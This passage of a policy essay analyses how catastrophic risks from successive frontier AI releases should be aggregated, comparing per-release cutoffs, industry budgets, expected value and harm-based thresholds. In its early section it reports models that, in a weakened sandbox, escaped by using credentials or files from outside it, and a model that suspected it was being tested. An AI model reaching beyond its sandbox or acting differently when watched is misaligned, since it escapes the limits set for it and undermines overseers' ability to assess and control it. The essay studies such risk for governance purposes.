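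Anthropic had already raised the rating on 1 September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the difference between those two cards doesn't by itself show that Opus 5.5 was more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after recent disclosures, discussed in its August Risk Report, about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Those disclosures concerned its models in general, so although Opus 5 hadn't changed since July, Anthropic would presumably no longer have called its risk very low.

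A rule triggered only by a significantly more capable model would not have prompted this change. Incidents gave Anthropic a reason to reconsider, and it had an occasion to do so because it reports regularly on all its models.

The August report is also relevant to whether the risks of successive models should be added up. Its argument focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and deals with the others in a separate section. Anthropic argues there that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. If its models are similar enough to support that inference, their risks depend partly on shared facts, such as whether its training methods produce hidden misalignment, and adding up the risk of each release would exaggerate the danger. But a mistake about those shared facts would then affect every model. Anthropic acknowledges that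 its argument is limited by the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic gave the same rating again in November, to Mythos 5.2. "Low" has therefore covered models that behave quite differently. Anthropic tested them on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

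| Model | Alignment risk rating | Scenarios in which it reached outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Low | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Low | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but that doesn't necessarily mean the rating should have fallen. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titles his discussion of the card's alignment section "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning a change from the previous assessment. Readers of such an update have to go back to the last full report to find the baseline.

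Ratings such as "low" are also hard to add up because they don't specify a probability or a period. Three "low" ratings in a row don't establish whether the combined risk over those months was also low.

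## How do the repairs perform on a series of AI releases?

Comparing the repairs on a series of AI releases requires invented probabilities, so none of the figures below is an estimate of the real risk from AI. Suppose a catastrophe is an event that kills a million people and the cutoff is 1 in 10,000.

In the steady series, a company makes 30 releases, each adding an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.15%. If six companies do the same, the chance across all 180 releases is about 0.9%. But if every release depends on one shared unknown, such as whether a common training method produces a hidden flaw, the total chance stays near 1 in 20,000 however many releases there are.

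In the rising series, a company starts with a model that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later release raises the company's total risk by 30%. Total risk is the chance that any of the company's models ever causes a catastrophe if it releases no more models.

| Release | Total risk after it | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 53,000 |
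| 9 | 1 in 9,400 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 14 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 165 |

The total risk passes the cutoff at release 9, but no single release adds more than the cutoff until release 15. Comparing each release with the previous one can't reveal this growth, because every release raises the total by the same 30%.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn of a similar "boiling frog" build-up of risk when several companies each lower their safeguards a little.

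### Eight verdicts

The table shows which risks get no weight under each rule. A company may still decide to take a risk that counts if the benefits are large enough.

| Rule | Ignored in the steady series | Ignored in the rising series |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on each release | All 30 releases | Releases 1 to 14 |
| Cutoff on one company's total | Releases 1 and 2 | Releases 1 to 8 |
| Cutoff on the total of six companies | The industry's first 2 releases | The industry's first 11 releases |
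| Tail Discounting, ranking the change each release makes | All 30 releases | Releases 1 to 14, and part of each later one |
| Tail Discounting, ranking final outcomes, with no other danger | Releases 1 and 2, or all 30 if each danger passes before the next release | Releases 1 to 8, and most of release 9 |
| Tail Discounting, ranking final outcomes, with a background risk above the cutoff | Nothing | Nothing |
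| Abnormality cutoff | Everything or nothing, depending on the evidence | Everything or nothing, depending on the evidence |
| Expected value | Nothing | Nothing |

A cutoff on each release gives no protection against steady accumulation. The company could make 300 releases, with a total risk of about 1.5%, and ignore the risk of each one. The cutoff gives some protection against the rising series because the steps grow, but the company can weaken that protection by taking smaller steps. If it splits each release into two updates that each raise the total by about 14%, no step exceeds the cutoff until the total has reached 0.076%, nearly twice what it could reach with undivided releases.

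A cutoff on the company's total risk starts counting releases at the third steady one and the ninth rising one. But it leaves out other companies' risks, so if six companies each ignore two steady releases, they ignore a combined risk of 0.06%, six times the cutoff. The rule also depends on what counts as one company. A developer can ignore four releases instead of two by moving half its models into a subsidiary, while two developers that merge can ignore only two between them.

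Applying the cutoff to the whole industry removes that loophole. This is the second reading of Kosonen's Collective Difference-Making, with companies as the agents. In the steady series, the third release's risk counts, whichever company makes it, so a careful company releasing third must weigh a risk that two earlier companies could ignore. The rule also requires someone to judge whether the risks are independent. If the 180 releases all depend on one shared unknown, they carry no more risk together than the first one did, and the rule correctly ignores them all. Mistaking independent risks for shared ones would understate the total by a factor of about 180.

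Tail Discounting gives three different answers. If the company ranks the change each release makes, the result is almost the same as with a cutoff on each release, except that from release 15 Tail Discounting counts only the excess over 0.01%. Release 15 adds a risk of 0.0118%, of which 0.0018% counts.

If the company ranks final outcomes, its own earlier models become part of the background. In the rising series, the risk from the first eight releases fits inside the ignored tail. Release 9 pushes the total past the tail's limit, so about a quarter of the risk it adds counts, and every later release counts in full. Unlike in the canister case, the company's risk accumulates without anyone defining a series. But this works only while the earlier models are still dangerous. If each release's danger has passed before the next release, the tail is empty again every time, and the company ignores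 all 30 steady releases.

Other dangers can also fill the tail. If a pandemic or a rival's model already has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, the risk from every release counts in full, starting with the first. A developer in a crowded industry must then weigh risks that a lone developer could ignore, whereas companies usually treat their rivals' risks as a reason to give their own less weight.

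The abnormality cutoff doesn't depend on any of these probabilities. If the company has tested every model so well that a catastrophe would need a special explanation, it may ignore both series, including a total risk of 1 in 38. If nobody can give a reason why a catastrophe shouldn't happen, the company has to count even the 1 in 333,000 added by the first release in the rising series. New evidence can change the verdict. After one model has broken out of a test environment, another escape needs less explanation, so an incident could require the company to count the whole series. One carelessly tested release could do the same, because a series is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member.

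To apply expected value, we need an estimate of the benefits. Suppose each release saves 80 lives, for example through better medicine. Each release in the steady series adds 50 expected deaths, so the company should make all 30 and accept the 0.15% total risk. If each release saved only 40 lives, it should make none. In the rising series, release 13 adds about 70 expected deaths and release 14 adds about 91, so if each release saves 80 lives, the company should stop after release 13. The total risk by then is 0.03%, three times the cutoff.

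A cutoff on the company's total risk can be stricter than expected value. At release 9, the expected deaths that count jump from zero to 106, because those from earlier releases now count too. A company that decides one release at a time will refuse release 9 because 106 exceeds the 80 people it would save, although the release adds only 24 expected deaths. A company that plans ahead to release 13 will go ahead, since the five releases would save 400 people against 303 expected deaths.

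Expected value also requires planning ahead when releases share an unknown. The first release then carries all 50 expected deaths and the other 29 add none. If each release saved only 10 lives, the programme would save 300 lives against those 50 expected deaths, even though the first release would look like a mistake by itself. The answers also depend heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If it would kill a billion people, each steady release causes 50,000 deaths in expectation, far more than the 80 lives it saves.

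### A budget for the total

A cumulative risk budget puts whole-policy evaluation into practice. Someone sets a limit on total risk, each release uses up part of it, and once none is left, the company needs special permission for further releases.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes close to this proposal. It asks developers to define a risk tolerance, the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and eventually to express it as a product of probability and severity. For now, it suggests pairing a described scenario with a number, such as a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. At the time, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

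If six companies each apply the 10% limit to their own models, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model enables such damage could reach 47% a year. The definition refers to society's tolerance for AI systems as a whole, so the six would have to share the 10%.

Aviation has a regulator that divides up the acceptable risk. According to the framework, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In its guidance, the agency derives that figure by allowing about one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, then dividing that allowance among the roughly 100 kinds of failure it assumes could cause one.

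AI has no equivalent yet. In its blueprint for a US federal framework, OpenAI argues that decisions about managing frontier risks belong to representative government, not to companies acting alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself, and publish an annual aggregate report. An industry total would fit naturally in that report.

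Whoever sets the budget must also divide it. Suppose the industry's budget is 1 in 10,000 a year. Six equal shares would be 1 in 60,000 each, which isn't enough for one steady release, and a company could get a second share by splitting in two. A common pool would allow two steady releases a year, but companies would race to make them first. Tradable permits would fix the total however many companies held them, but they would go to whoever could pay most, whether or not that company's models did the most good.

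### Adding up harm instead of probability

A budget needs a common unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose the expected harm that AI adds each year. For each route to harm, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, they multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the results for all the routes, and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public programming interface.

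Adding the routes together stops a company from making a model look safe by listing many small dangers separately. Comparing the model with a world without AI also keeps the baseline from rising with each release.

In their worked example, the model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without help. To keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow. That implies a public release would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The authors call their inputs illustrative. The 1.5% depends on an estimate that cybercrime already causes $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, and the true figure could plausibly be a fifth of that or twice that.

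They took the $1 billion figure from California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, and they note that their own figure is an annual total. The difference is another example of division by outcome, because forty attacks that each cause $50 million in damage add up to $2 billion without any of them reaching the law's threshold.

The method currently measures one model at a time, so six companies could each stay just below $1 billion and together add nearly $6 billion, although the real total would be lower if the same criminals switched between models. A common threshold also needs someone to enforce it, and Anterola and colleagues find that no such enforcer exists. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard that all developers share.

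### Does surviving a release refill the budget?

An annual budget resets every January, regardless of the risk taken in earlier years. If the industry uses all of a 1 in 10,000 budget each year, it runs a total risk of about 0.3% over 30 years. A budget that never resets would allow two steady releases and then no more.

The example of the twins with the canisters raised this question about a risk that had entirely passed. AI releases differ in how long their dangers last. The danger that a model escapes during training may end when the run does, if the company deletes the model. If a company lets anyone download a model, it can't withdraw it, so the danger continues for as long as people keep copies. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, withdrawing it prevents later misuse but not the harm from what users have already learned.

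It therefore seems reasonable to count only outstanding risks against a company's budget and to return the allowance when a danger ends. But such a budget limits only the risk that exists at any one time. If each steady release stops being dangerous within six months, a company can make one every six months for 15 years and never have more than 1 in 20,000 outstanding, but the 30 releases together still carry the full 0.15% risk. A regulator who cares about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens has to count the risks that people have already survived when choosing the budget, even if individual companies get their allowance back.

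Safe releases can also justify a lower estimate of the next one's risk, which is a better reason for allowing it than a refund. The effect may be small, though. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a company's methods are perfectly safe and a 1% chance that each release has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe. The estimated risk from the first release is 1 in 20,000. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the methods are dangerous has fallen from 1% to about 0.86%, and the estimated risk from the next release has fallen by only 14%, to about 1 in 23,000.

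### Adding up numbers nobody is sure of

In the steady series, each release's risk is known. Suppose instead that evaluators think the risk from a release is probably 1 in 100,000, but see a 1 in 10 chance that it is really 1 in 2,000. Over 30 releases, their best guesses add up to 0.03%. But the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, is about 1 in 17,000 per release, which adds up to about 0.18%, six times as much. A budget should use the averages, because the best guesses leave out the unlikely case in which the risk is much higher.

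The total may be far from either figure. If the evaluators have made the same mistake about every release, perhaps because they use the same tests each time, the true total is either 0.03% or about 1.5%. Averaging over many releases doesn't reduce an error common to all of them.

Evaluators are also far from being able to measure probabilities this small. In Anterola and colleagues' data, one model completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which they report is consistent with a success rate of roughly 3% to 56%. Evaluators can test that capability directly, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who would misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes modeling a set of representative scenarios and translating an overall risk threshold into one for each scenario. It acknowledges that this approach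 probably underestimates the total risk if harms are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the damage.

Other industries leave a margin for error. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online proposal to adapt budgets from nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI, notes that pharmacologists divide doses by uncertainty factors of 100 to 1,000. A factor of 100 would be very strict here, because a release with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 would count as 1 in 1,000, ten times the whole industry's annual budget. The people who set the budget and those who set the margin would need to agree on both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for.

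*Open Problems* also discusses offsets. Some established safety standards accept a new risk if equal or greater reductions have been made elsewhere. A developer might claim credit for a model that helps software companies find and fix security flaws. Like expected value, offsets count benefits in the budget, but the developer has an incentive to overestimate its credits. The paper also says there is little research on whether traditional ways of combining risks work for frontier AI.

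Developers would face more pressure to underestimate risk as the budget ran out. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's reasons for replacing its old policy was that crossing a threshold triggered such burdensome measures that the company had an incentive not to declare it. A budget creates the same incentive at every release, so somebody other than the developer should check the estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A numerical budget would depend on them even more.

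### "Someone else would release it anyway"

A company can object to any risk budget by arguing that if it held back, a rival would release an equally dangerous model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would soon release an equivalent model, and that the rival's model would fully replace the company's. Holding back a steady release then prevents 5 expected deaths instead of 50, and gives up 8 expected lives saved instead of 80. The release is still worth making, because the ratio of benefit to harm is unchanged. If the release saved only 40 lives, holding back would prevent 5 deaths and give up 4 lives saved, so the release would still be wrong. When rivals would replace the harm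 and the benefit equally, a likely rival release lowers the stakes of the decision without changing which choice is right.

To justify a release that would otherwise be wrong, the company has to name a benefit that its rival wouldn't provide. Its own profit is such a benefit, but it wouldn't persuade the people at risk. Anthropic gives a better reason, that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. That could be true, but the case for the release then depends on the value of that research, and the company should have to estimate that value as carefully as the risk.

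Full replacement is also unusual. Williams and colleagues identified six companies whose safety frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. They argue that lowering one company's safeguards to a rival's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold:

- People who want to cause harm know about the rival's riskier model.
- They can switch to it easily.
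- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since two models may have different strengths. Accidents are even harder to replace, because harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

They also say that if one model that might escape human control has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double that probability. This is right if the risks are independent. In the steady series, if one of the six companies stayed out, the industry's risk would fall from about 0.9% to about 0.75%, provided the others didn't make extra releases in response. But if all 180 releases depend on one shared unknown, one company staying out changes nothing, and the replacement argument is correct. A company that relies on the argument should therefore have evidence that its model would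 fail for the same reasons as its rivals' models.

Some frameworks' thresholds depend on whether another model could replace the one being assessed. Meta's framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company will stop development if it can't reduce such a risk. If two companies followed this rule and each had a model sufficient to enable the scenario, neither would have to stop, because the scenario could occur with the other's model.

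Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a related rule in a model bill. All the frontier developers in the chain behind a catastrophe would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed.

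An industry budget answers the objection before any harm occurs. If one company holds back and a rival takes its place, the rival draws on the same budget, so the total stays within the limit. This works only if the budget binds the rival too. GovAI accordingly argues that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Without a binding budget, a company can at least publish both the full risk of each release and the smaller risk that remains after allowing for what rivals would do. For a steady release with a 90% chance of replacement, the two figures are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000. If all six companies published only the smaller figure, the risks in their 180 reports would add up to 0.09%, when the real total would be 0.9%.
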